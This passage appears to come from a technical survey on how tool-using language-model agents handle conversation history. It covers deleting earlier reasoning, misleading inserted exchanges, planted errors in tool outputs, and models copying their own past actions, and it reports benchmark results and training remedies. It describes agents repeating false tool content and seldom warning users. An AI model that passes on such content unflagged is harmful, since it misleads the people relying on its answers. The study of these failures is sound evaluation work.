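The gains were smaller for Qwen3 models on the multi-turn part of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* compared conversation histories that differed only in whether they included earlier reasoning. Including it raised the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 3 to 5%, and the paper reports an overall gain of 2 to 5% for reasoning models. The random seed alone can shift scores on this benchmark by up to about 3%. The gain is probably real, since the comparison averages three seeds and both models improved, but its lower end is close to the variation between seeds.

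DeepSeek-V4-Flash seems to depend even less on its old reasoning. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found no significant loss across 14 tests that deleted between a quarter and all of it. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 80 tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. Deleting all past reasoning while keeping tool calls and outputs raised its average score from 62.7 to 71.8, though its coding score barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the security tasks, where deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens also raised the score by 20 points, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

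Keeping the model's earlier reasoning can hurt performance. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports that doing so lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average scores on three of four conversation tasks without tools.

### Reasoning now or notes from earlier

Earlier reasoning might help because it stores facts, or it might matter little because the model can reason afresh at every step. The file-lock experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi tests which explanation holds. An agent has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. At the start, it sees whether each file is locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file, and a message names the file but not its new state, so the agent has to work out the current state from the history.

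The researchers varied whether the model reasoned before each command and which parts of its earlier turns it could still read. The table shows what share of the model's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file.

| Reasons before acting | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
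| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Commands and replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands, replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

For Qwen3-8B in the shorter episodes, reasoning before each command lowered the error rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping earlier reasoning lowered it by a further 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. In the longer episodes, keeping earlier reasoning lowered the error rate by 2.8 points, so it may become more useful as there is more to keep track of.

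Keeping the model's earlier reasoning helped more when the model didn't reason afresh before acting. At 400 saved decision points per model, it cut violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Some of this drop was due to caution, as Qwen3.5-9B safely moved only 24 log files when it relied on its earlier reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without it.

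Notes can also go out of date. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B's earlier reply correctly said that a file was unlocked, and then a message announced that the lock had switched. When the model acted without reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 10 cases if it couldn't see the old reply and in 31 if it could. With the reply visible, reasoning before acting reduced the errors from 31 to 21. All 21 involved files whose locks had also switched earlier, and numbering the announcements roughly halved such errors.

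Even when the researchers placed a correct, current table of every lock just before the command, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 32% of its attempts. It broke the rule in 49% of attempts with neither the table nor its reasoning, and in 6% with its own reasoning. A developer who copies key facts into the context therefore can't assume that the model will act on them.

The experiment is only an analogy for missing tool outputs, because the full record of events stayed in context throughout. Mouseli and Moayedi expect that notes may matter more when a program removes earlier observations.

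### Lost information or an unfamiliar format?

Deleting earlier reasoning may have hurt M2 by removing information it needed or by making the input less like its training data. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax fine-tuned M2 on trajectories that alternate reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. Deleting the reasoning therefore changes the format as well as removing information, and MiniMax's comparison can't separate the two effects.

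The information can't consist of facts about the outside world as long as the tool outputs stay in the context. The model wrote its reasoning from the request, those outputs and its own knowledge. Let $s$ be the hidden state of the shop's database, $x$ the request, and $r$, $a$ and $o$ all the reasoning, calls and outputs so far. Then

$$I(s; r \mid x, a, o) = 0$$

because the database affects the reasoning only through the outputs. The model loses its own work instead, such as plans, conclusions and rejected options, which it has to reconstruct. Once a program also removes outputs, this information is usually greater than zero, and the reasoning may hold the only copy of a fact.

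*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a result consistent with this on τ²-bench, where M2 lost most. It tested how well records of Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking's attempts predict success. A predictor given only the reasoning ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 89% of the time. With only the calls and outputs, the figure was about 91%, and adding the reasoning made almost no difference. Keeping the reasoning can still help the model, though, because it doesn't have to work out the same conclusions again.

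Format alone can have effects as large as those seen on BFCL. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, models scored 6 to 8% higher when given the history in their usual message format than when given the same information, including the reasoning, as one long user message. This gain was larger than the gain from keeping the reasoning.

In a side experiment on the file locks, Mouseli and Moayedi ran Qwen3-8B with the history written as plain text instead of chat messages. Deleting the old reasoning raised the violation rate from 7.6% to 17.7%, compared with a rise from 1.4% to 1.9% in the chat format. With only bare commands in its plain-text history, the model mostly stopped reasoning, writing fewer than 20 characters before the command in 87% of turns, compared with 13% when its old reasoning was kept. Most of the harm seems to have come from the model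 imitating the format of a history without reasoning, and little from losing what the reasoning said. A developer can check for this by measuring how much the model writes before each command once the old reasoning is deleted.

An unfamiliar format isn't always harmful, though. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which normally keeps its earlier reasoning when it uses tools, still performed well without it. The computer-use agents in *UI-Mate* did better when they received earlier reasoning, even though their training had left it out, so in that case the benefit of the content outweighed any harm from the unfamiliar format.

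None of these results settles the question for M2. One test would keep M2's reasoning blocks but fill them with reasoning from another task, preserving the format without the original information. Another would move the conclusions into an ordinary message, keeping the information but not the reasoning format. Both tests need careful controls, because any edit to the history can affect the model. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) deleted reasoning blocks from only one of two histories, and the model's internal activity differed even before the plan under study.

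### When can a note replace an output?

A note in the model's earlier reasoning can replace a tool output if it contains what the model will need, stays in the context and is still true. If the refund agent writes "order 7F-20931, paid by card" after its lookups, it can issue the refund without the output of either lookup, but a note without the order ID would not be enough.

Reasoning preserves conclusions more easily than exact text. LexiHorizon's reasoning usually preserved the evidence for the final answer, but coding agents need exact lines from files, which they are unlikely to copy into their reasoning in full. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted a random share of old outputs and left all the reasoning, Trae agent later reread 21% to 28% of the deleted file contents but only 7% to 9% of those still in its history. Its reasoning evidently didn't contain everything it needed.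 With full histories, it typically reread something after 12 turns, and a model can't easily predict which line it will need that much later.

An agent also doesn't need a note once its content is available elsewhere. Wang, Luo and colleagues resumed an office task from a saved point. The agent scored 0.87 with either all its earlier reasoning or only the latest step, but 0.76 without the latest step. At a later point, when the agent had already saved the relevant code to disk, deleting the reasoning didn't change the score. In another test, they hid an error message the agent had already seen. In all nine trials, the agent ran another command and got the same error. When the message was visible, it went straight to fixing the code.

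For facts that change, a new lookup is safer than a note. A note such as "None in stock" may be wrong by the time the customer replies, and the file-lock results suggest that a model acting without fresh reasoning would often rely on it anyway.

Finally, the note helps only if the chat template keeps it. Qwen 3.5 always deletes reasoning from before the user's latest message, while Qwen 3.8 27B keeps it by default, according to *thinking history*, a guide from the model-hosting company Fireworks. If the shop uses observation masking along with a template that deletes reasoning, the order ID can disappear from both the tool output and the note. The agent could prevent this loss by including the ID in its visible reply when it offers the refund, since neither the masking nor the template removes that reply.

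## How do tool-using models cope with misleading histories and wrong tool outputs?

Tool-using models often follow misleading or false information in their context, even when they would have acted correctly without it. In *When History Lies*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) inserted misleading exchanges into customer-service conversations and found that 32.1% of a small model's correct decisions became wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in search results, and 14 models repeated them in 68.0% of cases on average. Models also copy their own earlier actions, which can trap them in a loop.

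These experiments add or change material in the context instead of removing it, so they are only an analogy to history truncation. But they show that keeping old material has a downside.

### Using an output and trusting it

If changing the order ID in output 1 changes which order the model refunds, the model is using that output, as the developer wants. Yang and colleagues make the same kind of change, but they count it as a failure when the model follows the altered information.

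Both interpretations can be right, depending on whether the model had a way to notice the error. If the customer had quoted her order number, or the altered record listed a toaster instead of a kettle, the model should have stopped to check. A test of whether a model uses a tool output therefore needs a fact that the model can get only from that output. A test of whether it trusts outputs without checking them needs an output that conflicts with something else the model knows or can read.

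Models also make errors when they rely too little on tool outputs. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev et al., 2026) collects answers that contradict a correct tool output, leave out something the user needed from it, or add claims it doesn't support. Training a model to doubt its tools could make such errors more common.

### Misleading exchanges that leave the right action unchanged

Wu and colleagues took conversations from an airline and a shop and stopped each one at a point where the agent should either make a particular tool call or reply without calling a tool. They prepared three versions of the context: the original history, the same history with a misleading exchange inserted before the latest request, and a summary of only the reliable facts. The instructions, tools, latest request and correct next action were the same in all three.

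They used eleven types of misleading exchange. The last column gives hypothetical versions for the refund.

| What the exchange distorts | Types | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the task | An unsupported claim that a step is complete; an irrelevant lookup; a tool that is no longer available | An earlier reply says the customer's details are confirmed, but they aren't |
| The record to act on | The same tool used on another record; several lookups of other records | An earlier call refunds order 7F-88146 |
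| The way to call the tool | A wrong field name that causes an error; an outdated name that seems to work; a missing field; an extra field; a different format; a different unit | An earlier call writes the ID as 7F/20931 and seems to succeed |

Human reviewers checked 1,000 examples and accepted 93.7% of them on every criterion, including whether the right action was still right.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the inserted exchange overturned 29.4% of the correct decisions that required a tool call and 40.5% of those that required a plain reply. The model often copied the misleading detail. When the exchange used the right tool on another record, 34.8% of the model's calls contained that record's identifier.

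The 32.1% probably includes some effect of the extra text, because Wu and colleagues had no neutral exchange of the same length for comparison. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) included this control in *The Cost of Failure*, which tested Qwen3-8B on simulated household tasks. Inserting three turns with failed actions lowered the model's success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points, while inserting three neutral turns of the same length lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9. About two thirds of the loss therefore came from adding turns rather than from the failed actions in them.

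Wu and colleagues also tested larger models. They score each model by averaging the share of required calls it gets completely right and the share of cases needing no call in which it makes none.

| Model | Misleading history | Original history | Reliable facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.2% | 67.1% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9% | 84.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 71.7% | 87.7% |
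| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.9% | 58.3% | 66.1% |

The misleading exchange lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by 20 points, but Qwen3-32B's by only 6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 1. Stronger models may be harder to mislead, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored poorly on the original histories, which left fewer correct decisions to overturn. It had also written the misleading exchanges. All four models did better with only the reliable facts than with the original history, so deciding from even an ordinary conversation is harder than deciding from a good summary.

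### A teacher that reads only the reliable facts

To make models more robust, Wu and colleagues developed a training method called Oracle-OPD. The student reads the misleading history and writes a reply. A teacher, whose weights stay fixed, reads the reliable facts and the student's reply so far, and assigns its own probabilities to each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

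$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_p)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_p, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x_o, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x_p$ is the context with the misleading history, $x_o$ is the context with the reliable facts, and $y$ is the student's reply. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the student $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher $\pi_T$ match. In deployment, the student runs without the teacher, using the ordinary history.

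The usual risk with a better-informed teacher is that the student learns to guess. Oracle-OPD should largely avoid this because the misleading exchange adds to the history without removing anything. The right order ID is still in the student's context, so the student can learn to choose it over the wrong one.

With Qwen3-1.7B as both teacher and student, Oracle-OPD raised the score on misleading histories from 47.2% to 87.0%. Ordinary SFT on the right actions reached 66.3%, mainly because it made the model less likely to call tools. The SFT model correctly made no call in 98.3% of cases that needed none, but got only 34.2% of required calls right, down from 58.1% before training.

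Oracle-OPD's advantage over SFT almost disappeared with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. This model scored 92.2% after SFT, 90.8% after Oracle-OPD with an untuned teacher, and 93.0% after Oracle-OPD with a teacher first fine-tuned on the reliable facts. Wu and colleagues did not train the 32-billion-parameter model.

Giving the teacher reliable facts mattered more than training on the student's own replies. The 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 75.6% when the teacher read the original history instead of the reliable facts. It scored 85.0% when the teacher read the reliable facts but training used the recorded correct replies. Training on the student's own replies added only two points to that score and took about 60 GPU-hours instead of 13.7.

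Testing the trained models on the original histories creates a train-test mismatch, because their training histories all contained misleading exchanges.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Misleading history | Original history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary SFT | 66.3% | 58.8% |
| Oracle-OPD | 87.0% | 84.5% |

On the original histories, the SFT model did worse than the untrained model, but the Oracle-OPD model improved by 17 points, so part of what it learned was how to do these tasks better. On the misleading histories, it improved by 40 points. For six tools that were never the right choice in training, the Oracle-OPD model made 74.5% of the calls correctly with the original history, about the same as the untrained model's 73.7%.

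Telling the model to ignore failed or irrelevant history raised its score on misleading histories by only 1.3 points. These tests cover single decisions, so they don't show how often a misled agent would recover later in the conversation.

### When the tool output itself is wrong

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with a search tool, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran Python code. They altered the relevant part of each tool's output and counted how often the false content appeared in the final answer.

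| Tool | Repeated a plausible error, average | Range across models | Repeated it despite answering correctly without the tool, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 41.1–83.4% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 22.5–61.4% | 26.8% |
| Python code | 35.5% | 4.9–60.4% | 33.5% |

The last column comes closest to measuring unchecked trust. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without searching, but several answered "Albert II" when given the altered results.

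Models sometimes had good reason to follow the search results. Every altered set of results contained the false answer and left out the right one, so another search would only repeat the error. For facts that change quickly, a model should usually prefer search results to its memory. Facts that never change give stronger evidence of misplaced trust, because false results still led models to abandon 53.9% of the answers they had got right on their own.

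The models had a better chance to catch errors from the Python program, which multiplied every number in its output by the same factor. An agent could have exposed the fault by printing the number 1. Models repeated plausible errors 14.7% of the time when the answer had the wrong sign and 56.3% of the time when the sign was right, so they seem to have noticed obvious errors more readily than subtle ones.

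Six models also received the same wrong number in the user's message. They repeated it in 1.8% of cases, compared with 40.2% when it came from the Python program. The two set-ups also differed in whether the models had access to tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

Models often noticed a conflict without correcting it. When Qwen3-235B with thinking repeated a wrong result from the Python program, its reasoning had mentioned a problem with the output in 96.0% of cases and the right value in 64.2%. Across the search and Python tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content warned the user.

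Stronger models had the same weakness. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated the plausible error 49% to 59% of the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, the rate was 33% to 40%. Each model tried each question once, and the researchers did not test these four with the other tools.

Tools' natural errors may mislead models less often than planted ones. *ToolGate* (2026) examined a vision-language agent whose tools sometimes misread images. When the tool was wrong and the agent's earlier answer was right, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. A model labelled the tool outputs as right or wrong, and two labelling runs disagreed on at least one label in 35% of cases.

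*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents can do worse with persistently misleading tool outputs than with no evidence.

### What reduced misplaced trust?

Yang and colleagues gave six of the models one of three extra instructions. The table shows how often the models repeated plausible errors.

| Instruction | Web search | Document summaries | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
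| Compare the output with your own knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting outputs with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Telling models to compare outputs with their own knowledge reduced errors most for search and summaries, but it also made them reject some correct outputs, and their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to verify conflicts left that accuracy at 94.2%, so it better balances using outputs and checking them. Labelling search results as having low reliability reduced how often models repeated errors from 75.4% to 70.3%.

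Training helped less. SFT on successful searches with correct results raised the rate at which GPT-OSS-20B repeated planted errors by 12 percentage points. DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response over another, reduced repetition in all three models tested, but by less than 5 points. Yang and colleagues also used distillation to train a 12-billion-parameter model on its own replies, as Oracle-OPD does, and the model repeated errors more often.

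Training may have worked so much better for Wu and colleagues because the right information is still in the context in their test, so the model can learn a rule for choosing it. In the search test, the context supports only the false answer, so the model has to learn when to rely on its memory instead.

Letting the model decline to answer made a larger difference. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied services that return a well-formed but wrong number. Even after a warning, seven open models gave wrong answers in 70.1% of cases. A short prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer cut this to 18.2%. A control program that enforced checks cut wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7% for the open models and from 70.2% to 0.5% for three frontier models. The program achieved this by making the agents abstain rather than by finding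 the right number.

An agent can sometimes recover the right answer by checking again. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduced faults into files, databases and other tools used by four agents. A monitor compared the agents' claims with the tool outputs and gave the agents corrections to make. This raised the share of correct recoveries from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

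### Agents that copy their own earlier actions

A history can mislead a model even if every tool output in it is correct, because the model may copy its own past actions. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency conversational inertia.

In one maze experiment, an agent started from the same position with two different histories. In the first, the previous four moves led efficiently to that position. In the second, the agent had moved right, left, right and left. With a window of six rounds (a round is one observation and the agent's response), the agent with the looping history scored only 3.1. The original looping moves soon left the window, but by then the agent could have made similar moves that replaced them. Periodically clearing most of the history raised the score to 32.8.

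Wan and colleagues also found that a token in a new reply tends to attend to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies. They don't claim that this pattern causes the copying. They averaged their measurements over all attention heads in the final layer, so they can't identify a particular copying mechanism.

The wording of an earlier call can make a model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the context contained a failed call and its error message, the probability of choosing that call from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the call's wording accounted for 83% of the effect.

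If larger models behave the same way, observation masking would leave most of this problem in place, because it keeps the old calls in the context. Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the attempt led to the most repetition, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the failed call. However, Wang and colleagues found that deleting one earlier failed turn raised Qwen3-8B's task success by 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points.

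### Preference pairs from long and short contexts

Wan and colleagues used Context Preference Learning to train models to copy themselves less. At each step, the model proposes one action after reading the full history and another after reading only the latest six rounds. The program carries out the full-history action, so the recorded histories contain the loops and mistakes that the model should learn to escape. Once the history reaches 20 steps, the program stores pairs of differing actions and marks the short-history action as better. The method needs no rewards or expert demonstrations.

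The model then learns from these pairs through DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_s \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_s \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the short context, $a_s$ and $a_l$ are the actions proposed from the short and long contexts, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. The parameter $\beta$ scales the difference, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. Minimising the loss makes the model favour $a_s$ over $a_l$ more strongly than before. The training used 8,000 pairs and updated 0.4% of the model's parameters.

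Context Preference Learning assumes that the short-context action is better, which isn't always true. For example, if an order ID appears only before the latest six rounds, the full-history action may refund the right order while the short-context action uses an invented ID. The method would then mark the action with the invented ID as better. It therefore suits tasks in which recent observations contain most of what the agent needs.

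The second remedy, periodic clearing, requires no training. The history grows to 12 rounds, then the program deletes all but the latest one. Between deletions, the model can reuse stored computation, as it can when DeepMiner hides several outputs at once. Wan and colleagues compared periodic clearing with other ways of managing the context in eight simulated environments, including mazes, household tasks and online shopping.

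| Model | Full history | Six-round window | Summaries | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, preference-trained | 59.0 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference-trained | 47.9 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

Periodic clearing beat the six-round window by 4 to 5 points for Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, but by less than 1 point for Llama-3.1-8B before training. Preference training raised Qwen3-8B's scores by 2.0 to 4.6 points and barely changed Llama's. The training pairs came from the same eight environments as the tests, so the gains may be smaller in unfamiliar ones.

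Qwen3-8B gained most from preference training when it received the full history, although it had trained only on short contexts. On τ²-bench, by contrast, the truncation-trained Agent World Model agent did much worse with full histories. The difference may arise because Context Preference Learning changes the model much less and specifically discourages actions that long histories make more likely. Full histories still gave the trained Qwen3-8B its lowest score.

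Clearing also hurts performance when early information matters. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on household tasks with the full history and 54.5 with periodic clearing. On BrowseComp, Tongyi-DeepResearch scored 25.0% when clearing removed everything, no better than with a six-round window, and 29.3% when each clearing kept the latest six rounds. Clearing removes old actions and old tool outputs together, so these scores don't show how much of the gain came from less copying.

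Wan and colleagues did not test newer frontier models, and they ran Qwen3-8B without thinking. In the file-lock experiment, fresh reasoning made Qwen3-8B rely less on outdated notes, so thinking might also weaken conversational inertia. Repeating the maze test with thinking on would check this.
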